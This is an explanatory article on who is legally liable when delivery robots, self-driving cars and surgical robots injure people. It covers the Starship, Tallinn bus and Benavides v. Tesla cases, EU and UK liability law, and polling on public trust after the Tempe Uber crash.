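When a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the company holds most of the evidence, a problem Elaine Herzberg's relatives would also have faced in court. American law gives the pedestrian five main ways to claim compensation. They can argue that the operating company or its remote supervisor was negligent, that the robot's design was defective, or that its maker failed to warn people of a danger. They can also sue the owner of the site where the injury happened. A lawsuit from Tempe, where Herzberg died, uses three of these.

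### A parking attendant's suit against Starship

On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, 73, was working as a parking garage attendant on Arizona State University's Tempe campus when a six-wheeled Starship robot crossed in front of her. According to her complaint, as summarised in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), she tried to walk behind the robot, but it suddenly reversed, hit her lower leg and knocked her down. She is suing Starship for negligence and strict product liability. She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to step in or steered the robot into her.

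University police reported at the time that the robot drove away and then reversed a second time, and the officer documented a cut on her arm, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The lawsuit says doctors later diagnosed her most serious injury, a spinal fracture. Her lawyers say it has impaired her for life. Starship blames her own negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party. No court has yet decided who is right.

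A Starship employee asked the police for Perez's details so he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The offer is embarrassing for the company but probably of little use to Perez, since American courts generally do not accept an offer to pay or settle as proof of fault.

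The filing date could matter more, because Arizona normally gives an injured person two years to sue. FOX 10 Phoenix called the suit new at the end of July 2026 but gave no filing date. If Perez filed after September 2025 and no exception applied, Starship could ask the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence about the robot.

### Negligence by the company or its supervisor

To win on negligence, Perez has to show that Starship failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injuries. The quickest way to show a lack of reasonable care is to identify a safety law that the company broke, because Arizona courts can treat the breach itself as negligence if the law exists to protect people like the claimant. Arizona requires an agent of the company to actively monitor a delivery robot and be able to take control of it. Perez also alleges that the robot broke traffic law by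 failing to yield to her.

When no law was broken, the jury has to decide which precautions a reasonable company would have taken. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

Suppose a reversing alarm costs $20 per robot per year, one robot in 2,000 knocks someone down each year while reversing, and the average injury costs $100,000. The expected harm is $50 per robot per year. An alarm that prevented half of those injuries would prevent $25 of harm for $20, so leaving it out would be negligent. These figures are invented, and a real claimant would struggle to find the real ones. Most delivery-robot companies have no duty to report how often their robots knock people down, so nobody outside the company is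 likely to know.

A claim of poor monitoring is weakest on causation. A robot that starts reversing at 1 metre per second with someone a metre behind it hits that person in about a second. Drivers in automated cars take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so even an attentive supervisor could not have prevented the collision unless the danger was visible earlier. Starship can therefore argue that better monitoring would not have prevented the collision if the software reversed the robot, but not if the supervisor steered it backwards. Only the control logs and the supervisor's video can show which happened, which is presumably why the plaintiff alleges both.

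A claim against the supervisor personally is rarely worth much money. It matters mainly because a supervisor's carelessness usually makes the company liable too, as Vasquez's would have made Uber. The claim against the company can fail if the supervisor works for a contractor or lives abroad, or if it is unclear from the logs who was on duty.

Estonia has a simpler rule for remotely driven taxis. On 23 July 2026, an operator in Jüri was driving a taxi in Tallinn, about 15 km away, when it collided with another car at a junction. No one was injured. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026) reports that Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. That rule works when one person steers one car, but it would be unfair to someone who only answers requests from a dozen robots.

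The drone case with the clearest outcome began at Seattle's Pride parade in 2015, when a small drone hit a building and fell on a woman, knocking her unconscious. In 2017 a jury convicted its pilot, Paul Skinner, of reckless endangerment, and a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail. Skinner was flying the drone himself, so nobody could blame software or a distant employer. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, admitted a similar offence and received probation.

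A claimant may also sue companies other than the robot company. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist allegedly struck by a robot plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company. If Uber only took the order through its app, the cyclist would have to show that Uber had some control over how the robot operated or was careless in choosing the company that operated it.

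### Defective design

In a strict product liability claim, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but must prove that the robot was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the maker's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. Arizona courts use two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. A robot that reverses into someone it should have detected seems to fail the first test. For the second, an engineer would need to examine the robot's sensors, software version and recordings, and explain what a safer robot would have done.

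A claimant without an engineering expert can lose even when the machine plainly malfunctioned. During prostate surgery on Roland Mracek in Pennsylvania in 2005, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages, and the team finished the operation without it. Mracek sued the maker, Intuitive Surgical, over lasting injuries. A federal judge ruled against him in 2009, and an appeals court agreed in 2010, because he had no expert to show that the robot was defective or that a defect had caused his injuries. He also had not ruled out other causes, such as the risks of the surgery itself. Jurors would understand Perez's fall more easily, but she would need medical evidence that it caused her spinal fracture, especially as Starship blames pre-existing injuries.

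Starship can also object that product liability mainly covers companies that sell or supply goods, an argument that would have helped Uber. It makes its robots and uses them in its own delivery service, so it could argue that it never put this robot on the market. Arizona courts have extended strict liability to companies that lease goods and have allowed injured bystanders to sue under it, but a court could still decide that a company running its own machine is liable only for negligence.

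American workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault but usually prevents them from suing their employer for negligence, so factory workers often rely on product liability claims against manufacturers. In 1979 a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, after he climbed into a storage rack at a Michigan plant to collect parts. His family sued Litton Industries, the maker of the automated storage system, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million. The jury held Litton liable, even though Ford had sent Williams into the rack, because the system had too few safeguards for people who entered its working area. Litton later settled.

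### Failure to warn

Warnings in a manual cannot help a pedestrian who has never seen it. A bystander could therefore argue either that the maker failed to warn the people who operate the robot or that the robot failed to signal what it was about to do.

A second da Vinci case concerned the duty of the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive, to warn about its risks. Fred Taylor suffered serious complications after prostate surgery in Washington state in 2008. It was his surgeon's first operation with the robot without an experienced colleague supervising, and Taylor was heavier than the patients Intuitive recommended for beginners. A jury found for the company, but in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon.

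Where the same company makes and operates the robot, as Starship does, there is no hospital in between to warn. The claim then rests on the signal to people nearby, and the claimant has to show that a better signal would have changed the outcome. In the example of a person a metre behind the robot, a beep that began as the wheels started turning would give them one second to understand it and move. The claimant would have a stronger case by arguing that the robot should have beeped for three seconds before reversing, because most people could step away in that time. Starship could reply that people get used to alarms and ignore them, and a jury would have to weigh that against the burden of a short delay.

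### The owner of the site

A university, shopping centre or city that lets robots onto its land can also be liable if it failed to keep people there reasonably safe. The injured person must show that the owner knew, or should have known, about the danger and could have acted on it. The best evidence would be earlier complaints, incident reports, and a contract that let the owner set routes or speeds. Without such evidence, the owner can argue that it did not run the robot or know of a problem.

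Perez probably cannot sue the university, because workers' compensation would protect it if it was her employer. A student injured in the same way could sue, but would have to send a public university in Arizona a formal claim within 180 days and file the lawsuit within a year. The student would have longer to sue Starship.

Nearly a year after the crash, Herzberg's husband and daughter sued the state of Arizona and the city of Tempe, alleging that they had created unsafe conditions that contributed to her death, Legal Reader reported. The city could point to its signs telling pedestrians not to cross. A campus that kept its robots running after recording several collisions at the same garage entrance would find it harder to defend itself.

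### The bus collision in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot. Tallinn Transport, the city's bus company, said up to nine people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, misreported this as "at least nine".

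The two companies disagree about what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin reported for Estonia's public broadcaster that the robot had left before the police arrived (*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, 2026). According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a board member of the bus company said that the robot drove away and that the police would have to find out why. The bus company added that leaving without meeting the legal duties of someone involved in an accident may be an offence.

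Starship says its telemetry, the data the robot sends back, proves otherwise. The robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to the company's account in The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The robot could have waited by the road for a few minutes and left before the police came. It would still be unclear who decided to send it on, and whether Starship gave its details to the bus driver. The passengers had already fallen, so the answers hardly affect their claims for compensation. But they could affect whether a person or the company committed an offence, and whether the police could examine the robot as it was after the crash.

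Starship has largely conceded that the robot misread the signal. It blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. It rerouted its robots to avoid the junction while it investigated, and announced software changes, according to AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*. The company's head of operations called such situations exceptional. But it is normally dark at 6 p.m. in Tallinn in late October, and lit advertisements are common in cities, so a claimant could argue that anyone would expect a delivery robot to cope with both.

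The injured passengers may never need to make that argument. Estonian law makes the possessor of a motor vehicle liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, so they could probably claim from the bus company or its insurer, which could then try to recover the money from Starship. The passengers would avoid a dispute about software only because a bus was involved. A pedestrian knocked over by the robot would have had to claim from Starship.

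### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

Defendants in robot cases often argue that the human should have been paying attention. *Benavides v. Tesla* is the best recent example of how an American court deals with that defence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

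McGee settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, since he had admitted not driving safely. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that ground, partly because McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the failure-to-warn claim, partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

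The victims' expert on driver behaviour was Missy Cummings, an engineer who had also co-written the 2008 study of how many drones one person can supervise. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed Cummings to give the jury four main criticisms:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although it could have prevented this and General Motors did so with its own system.
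- The car judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which says little about where the driver is looking.
- It detected obstacles ahead, including a pedestrian and the edge of the road, but neither warned McGee nor braked.
- Tesla gave drivers no formal training, and its own survey found that nearly 7 per cent of respondents thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

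Tesla replied that McGee's hands had been on the wheel in the last 20 seconds. The judge thought this supported the victims, because the system had registered McGee as engaged when he was not paying attention. Tesla also argued that no industry standard required the changes Cummings wanted. The judge answered that meeting industry standards is evidence of a safe design but not conclusive proof. A robot maker that follows the ISO standards can therefore still lose a lawsuit over its design.

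In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and put the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida each party normally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Jurors do not use a formula to set such percentages, and these jurors did not have to explain theirs. The case also rested on strict liability, so they could assign Tesla a share of responsibility without finding it careless. The percentages reflect only the jurors' view of how much each party's conduct or product contributed to the harm, so another court could not apply them to a different robot.

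The victims' status as bystanders also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would have collected nothing, but Arizona would normally only reduce the payment.

The division of fault between operator and manufacturer would matter much less for a typical delivery robot. McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla was not responsible for his 67 per cent. Vasquez was Uber's employee, and Starship says it supervises its own fleet. When the inattentive person works for the company that built the machine, the company normally pays both shares, so the division makes no difference to the victim. It matters again when one company makes the robot and another runs it, as in most hospitals and warehouses.

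Insurance Journal reported that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August 2026. Business groups want the court to throw out the verdict.

Most of the money at stake in the appeal is punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment because it met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse, and because the jury put most of the fault on someone else. It cites a 2025 Florida appeals court decision that rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case. It also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of compensatory damages, which would cut Tesla's total to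 about $85 million. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla also says that a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If that cap is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total would be about $170 million.

The foundation has a good point that strict liability and punishment fit together badly, because punishment requires serious fault and strict liability requires none. But Tesla's handling of the evidence does not help its case for leniency. Electrek reported that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate misconduct, because it had denied having crash data that an independent researcher later recovered. Most people injured by a robot could not afford to hire such a researcher.

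### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would help people injured by robots claim compensation. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into their own laws. Claimants still have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but the directive makes this easier for complex machines.

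The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A maker remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Judges must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a delivery robot becomes worse at recognising pedestrians after an update, its maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it was first released.

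The directive's term "put into service" covers a machine that its maker uses commercially without selling it, so Starship could not easily argue that it never sold the robot, an objection available in Arizona. A company running a prototype on public roads might also fall under the directive, although courts would have to decide whether a test counts as commercial use.

The main changes concern evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

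- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

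If someone in Perez's position brought a claim in Europe, a robot reversing into them for no reason might count as an obvious malfunction. If not, the claimant could ask for the robot's logs, and Starship would risk losing if it withheld them. From January 2027, a delivery robot that could not detect people nearby would also break a mandatory rule under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and a court might then have to presume that it was defective.

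The directive would also have changed who paid in a case like *Benavides*. Under it, a maker cannot pay the victim less because a third party was also at fault. The maker has to pay first and then try to recover money from that party. The table applies three rules to the losses that the Florida jury found, although European courts usually award much less.

| Rule | What the maker owes bystanders | Who loses if the driver cannot pay |
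|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share, as in Florida | About $43 million | The bystanders |
| Full liability for each party at fault, as some American states allow | Up to $129 million | The maker |
| EU directive | Up to $129 million | The maker |

A company can still reduce what it pays if the injured person was also careless. It can also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove that defence. Robots in service before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies them. The Tallinn passengers therefore cannot use the new rules.

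The directive deals only with products, so it would not help someone show that a supervisor was watching too many robots, or that a restaurant sent a borrowed robot down a crowded pavement. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's law still governs negligence claims against operators.

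This gap is smaller than it looks for companies such as Starship that build the robots they operate, because an injured person can sue them as manufacturers. It is larger for a warehouse or hospital that buys a robot with no defects and supervises it badly.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom has dealt with the person in the driving seat more directly than the EU. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself if it passes a test requiring it to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is driving, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for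 things like insurance and must take over when the car properly asks them to.

The act only partly transfers criminal responsibility to the company. The company does not become guilty of dangerous driving in the user's place, but the regulator can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious if the omission leads to a death or serious injury. Individual managers can be guilty too. Prosecutors would therefore focus mainly on what a company knew and whether it told the regulator. These offences would fit Cruise's incomplete reports after its San Francisco crash better than ATG's poor supervision of its drivers.

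The act would not have protected Vasquez. It gives immunity to the user of an authorised car, but ATG's car was a prototype that needed someone to watch it. Britain still expects the safety driver in a test car to be responsible. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, including the maker. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or an update was at fault.

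Neither act was written for pavement robots. A pedestrian injured by one in Britain would have to prove negligence or claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly treat software on its own as a product.

### Strict liability or negligence for robots

These laws reflect a long disagreement about whether a company should pay whenever its machine injures someone or only if it was careless. For robots, proposals for the first approach usually make the operator strictly liable. The injured person would have to prove that the robot hurt them, but not that it was defective. Product liability does require proof of a defect, and claimants usually need an engineer to provide it.

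The most practical reason for strict liability is that it reduces the evidence an injured person needs. Perez would not need the control logs, the software version or an expert on reversing robots. The parties would dispute only whether the robot knocked her down, what injuries resulted, and whether she was partly to blame. It would also matter less to her whether the supervisor or the software had reversed the robot, so her lawyers would have less reason to pursue an individual worker.

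The legal scholar George Fletcher makes a second argument, based on fairness. Drivers on the same road expose each other to similar risks, but a pedestrian does not put a delivery company at comparable risk and gets no share of its profits. On this view, the company should pay for the harm as a cost of its business, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The economist Steven Shavell gave a third reason for strict liability in 1980. Negligence rules encourage a company to take reasonable precautions, but not to limit how much it uses a risky machine. Suppose one delivery in a million injures someone despite every reasonable precaution, and the average injury costs $100,000. The expected harm is 10 cents per delivery. If the company makes 8 cents profit per delivery and pays only for accidents caused by its own carelessness, it will keep expanding, although each delivery costs other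 people more than the company earns. Under strict liability it would lose 2 cents per delivery, so it would have to make its robots safer, run fewer of them or raise its prices.

Strict liability for robots can favour more harmful alternatives. Suppose a delivery by van causes 15 cents of expected harm, but the van company pays for only 6 cents of it because it is liable only when a driver was careless. A delivery by robot causes 10 cents of expected harm, and under strict liability the robot company pays for all of it. The law would then favour the van, although the robot causes less harm. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott made a version of this argument in 2018. He proposed that once a company proves its automated system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's mistakes by the standard of negligence.

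Abbott is right that a different rule for robots can discourage safer machines. But the distortion arises because vans face a more lenient rule, which Abbott would extend to robots. Applying strict liability to both would also remove the distortion, and Estonia and Germany already apply strict liability to motor vehicles. Abbott's test also requires reliable figures for how often robots and people injure others, which do not exist for delivery robots.

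Business groups argue more broadly that heavy liability discourages innovation. The Washington Legal Foundation warns that upholding the award in *Benavides* would discourage carmakers from developing safety technology. Its brief is about punitive damages, which are hard to predict and can be far larger than the harm. Ordinary strict liability is easier to insure because damages depend on the harm that robots actually cause. A start-up with no claims history might still pay a high premium at first, which a large company could absorb more easily. Strict liability could therefore reduce competition even if it did not stop innovation.

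Negligence suits can also reveal why an injury happened, because a jury deciding whether a company was careless hears about its staffing, warnings and internal complaints. Under strict liability, an insurer can pay the claim without anyone learning why the injury happened. Herzberg's relatives received compensation without a jury hearing such evidence, although the NTSB later carried out its own inquiry. No federal board routinely investigates injuries from delivery robots, so a negligence suit may be the only way to bring out the facts.

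The case for strict liability is strongest when a robot built, run and supervised by a single company injures a bystander in a public place. That company controls the evidence, can buy insurance, and usually has to pay for its supervisor's mistakes anyway. The case is weaker for surgery, where patients often suffer complications even when the robot works properly, and strict liability for every bad result would make the maker pay for those too. Injured factory workers already receive compensation without proving fault.

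Older aviation law offers a precedent for drones. Since 1920, English law has made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, on the reasoning that people below can do nothing to protect themselves. According to Singh and Singh, China's guidelines for testing self-driving cars similarly make whoever conducts a road test responsible for any damage, unless force majeure or a third party's intentional act caused it. Under a rule like that, Herzberg's relatives would have had a claim against Uber without proving anything about Vasquez's phone or the company's software.

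## Public trust after the crash, in cars and in other robots

In April 2018, a few weeks after Elaine Herzberg's death, 73 per cent of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 per cent the previous December. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the increase to recent incidents, including the Uber crash. The crash very probably frightened people, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of other events in the same weeks or show how long it lasted.

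Polls mostly measure stated trust, but whether a company can stay on the streets depends on whether people use its cars and tolerate them politically. Some people who say they are afraid still take driverless taxis, and some who would never ride in one are content for the city to allow them.

### AAA's surveys of drivers

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed Americans about self-driving vehicles since 2016. In its main question, drivers say whether they would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them inside, would be afraid, or are unsure.

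| Survey | Method | Afraid to ride (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Telephone | 78 |
| December 2017 | Telephone | 63 |
| April 2018 | Telephone | 73 |
| January 2019 | Telephone | 71 |
| January 2020 | Mostly online | About 60 |
| January 2021 | Mostly online | 54 |
| 2022 | Mostly online | 55 |
| January 2023 | Mostly online | 68 |
| January 2024 | Mostly online | 66 |
| January 2025 | Mostly online | About 60 |

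The samples are modest. AAA (2017) interviewed 1,012 adults, and *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (AAA, 2019) reported on 1,008, with a margin of error of 4 points. The January 2023 survey included 949 qualifying respondents (AAA), and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reported 888 for the January 2025 survey.

In 2020 AAA moved from telephone interviews to a panel that mostly answered online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier years. It reports that 12 per cent of respondents would trust the car and 28 per cent were unsure, so the 60 per cent in the table is the remainder.

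The share of people who were unsure rose from 7 per cent in April 2018 to 28 per cent in 2020. Much of that rise is probably due to the new survey method, since people pick "unsure" more readily when they can see it on a screen. The share who would trust the car fell over the same period, from 20 to 12 per cent. The apparent decline in fear between 2019 and 2020 therefore doesn't show that people had got over the crash. The last comparable figures are from January 2019, ten months after the crash.

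Survey results from 2020 onwards can be compared with one another, and they do not closely track the crashes. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) reported that fear of autonomous vehicles rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, a bigger rise than the one after Tempe. After that rise, in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the company lost its driverless permits. In the next survey, three months after the dragging, fear had slipped to 66 per cent.

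### What else could explain the rise in 2018

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 63% to 73%. If AAA interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as it did in 2017 and 2019, the standard error of the difference is √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,000 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.1 points, and the real rise was probably between 6 and 14 points.

But another crash was also in the news. On 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla confirmed a week later that Autopilot had been on. Fox Business' *Drivers quickly losing trust in self-driving cars after incidents* linked the survey to both companies. AAA's Ryan (2018), in *Consumer Acceptance on the Road to Autonomy*, described "a series of high profile crashes" since December and said the April questions had not mentioned them. Leaving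 them out was good practice, because a reminder could have frightened people, but it also means nobody knows which crash, if any, the respondents had in mind. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over Facebook users' data, broke the day before Herzberg's death and may have reduced trust in technology companies in general.

The change in fear also depends on the baseline. AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018) presented the fall in fear from 78 to 63 per cent during 2017 as drivers beginning to embrace the technology. In April 2018, fear was ten points higher than in December but still five points lower than in January 2017. The spring's crashes may have interrupted a real improvement, or fear may have been unusually low in December and likely to rise anyway. When asked in 2019 why fear had barely changed over several years, AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon,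 said it was "hard to say" (AAA, 2019).

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported that fear of self-driving cars rose most among millennials, from 49 to 64 per cent. Ryan thought this was because they followed technology news more closely, which is a reasonable guess. But with only a few hundred people in each age group, the difference between their 15-point rise and the overall 10-point rise could be noise.

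In April, AAA also asked people how they would feel about sharing the road with a self-driving car while walking or cycling, and 63 per cent said they would feel less safe. Its earlier surveys had asked only about sharing the road while driving, so AAA has no pre-crash figure for pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk was most like Herzberg's.

Other series have similar gaps. Pew Research Center asked about driverless cars in 2017 and 2021 but cautions that the figures are not directly comparable because the wording changed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey each summer and added questions on automation in 2018, after the crash. Its *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* (2022) describes the changes over those years as marginal. That result is equally consistent with a lasting loss of trust before the 2018 survey and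 with no loss at all.

### Twitter and the streets of Pittsburgh

Social media posts have exact dates, which makes it easier to compare opinion before and after a crash. Penmetsa and colleagues did this for the Uber and Tesla crashes in *Effects of the Autonomous Vehicle Crashes on Public Perception of the Technology* (2021) and found that tweets about self-driving cars became markedly more negative.

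The change in tone may overstate any change in opinion. A program that scores words will mark "self-driving car kills woman" as negative, even if the person posting it is just passing on the news and thinks no worse of the cars than before. Twitter users also differ from the general public. The study is good evidence that the crashes changed the conversation for a while, but only weak evidence of anyone's settled opinion.

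Unlike the national polls, a survey in Pittsburgh, where ATG was based, could reach people who met test cars daily. In 2017 the cycling organisation BikePGH surveyed about 1,100 of its members and other residents. A 2019 analysis of the answers by Penmetsa and another group of colleagues found that people who had come across a self-driving car while walking or cycling expected more safety benefit from the technology than people who had not. Uneventful encounters may build trust, although people who already like the cars may also be more likely to notice them.

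BikePGH repeated its survey in 2019 and asked whether the death in Arizona had changed people's opinion of sharing the road with self-driving cars. Most respondents said it had not, and most of the others had become more negative. This is the most direct evidence available on the effect of the Tempe crash, because the question was specifically about it. But people are poor judges of why they hold an opinion, and those who chose to answer a cycling group's questionnaire do not represent the city. The results suggest that familiarity with the cars reduces the effect of a distant accident, and a national sample would probably have reacted more strongly.

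### Fear, use and tolerance in 2026

Stated trust in Pew's latest survey is about what AAA's polls would suggest. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that 73 per cent of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, although Britain has had no comparable death. Much of the unease evidently arises without a crash like the one in Tempe.

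Use of driverless taxis has grown regardless. Waymo, Google's sister company, provides nearly half a million paid driverless rides a week in American cities, InsideEVs reports. Estimates of how many Americans have ever ridden in a driverless car range from Pew's 5 per cent to about 10 per cent in a Gallup poll covered by Gizmodo. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, puts the share at 7 per cent, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Sampling error alone can't explain these gaps, and some people may be counting rides in a friend's car with driver assistance. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5 per cent of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless taxi service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

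In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, against 5 per cent of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap with a looser definition of comfort, 72 per cent against 21. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the ride itself, because nervous people mostly avoid the cars. To find out, researchers would have to survey a group of willing and unwilling people, offer free rides to a random half, and then survey everyone again.

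According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' general impression of Waymo has declined this year, but more of them would consider using it.

Trusting self-driving cars apparently does not make people want less oversight of them. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 56 per cent opposed self-driving taxis in their own town, 85 per cent wanted the cars to pass special safety tests, and 79 per cent wanted a rule requiring a human backup driver. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that people in Texas support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and accountability from the companies. Three-quarters of the adults whom Batur and Pendyala surveyed thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and past riders were as likely to think so as anyone else.

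People seem to have more faith in a backup driver than in testing. In AAA's 2020 survey, 69 per cent would have felt safer with a backup driver in the car, while only 47 per cent would have felt safer knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections. Uber's car in Tempe had a backup driver, but she failed to prevent the crash, and the testing, supervision and emergency braking were inadequate.

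### How people divide blame between a driver and a machine

In 2020 Awad, Levine and colleagues published *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, an experiment with scenarios similar to the Tempe case. They described hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could override the first, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. In some versions the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. In others the main driver was driving safely until the second took over and caused the death.

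When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more. When both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine. The researchers concluded that the public may under-react to faulty software, and that juries left to set safety standards could set weak ones.

The Tempe crash matches the version of the experiment in which a machine drives and a human fails to step in. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, as one would expect from the experiment, but the resemblance is loose because prosecutors apply a criminal code and cannot charge a car. The fair comparison is between Vasquez and Uber, which prosecutors never charged.

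Two later experiments are more relevant to Vasquez's case. In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash but still blamed the driver most. So the public can understand automation complacency without excusing it.

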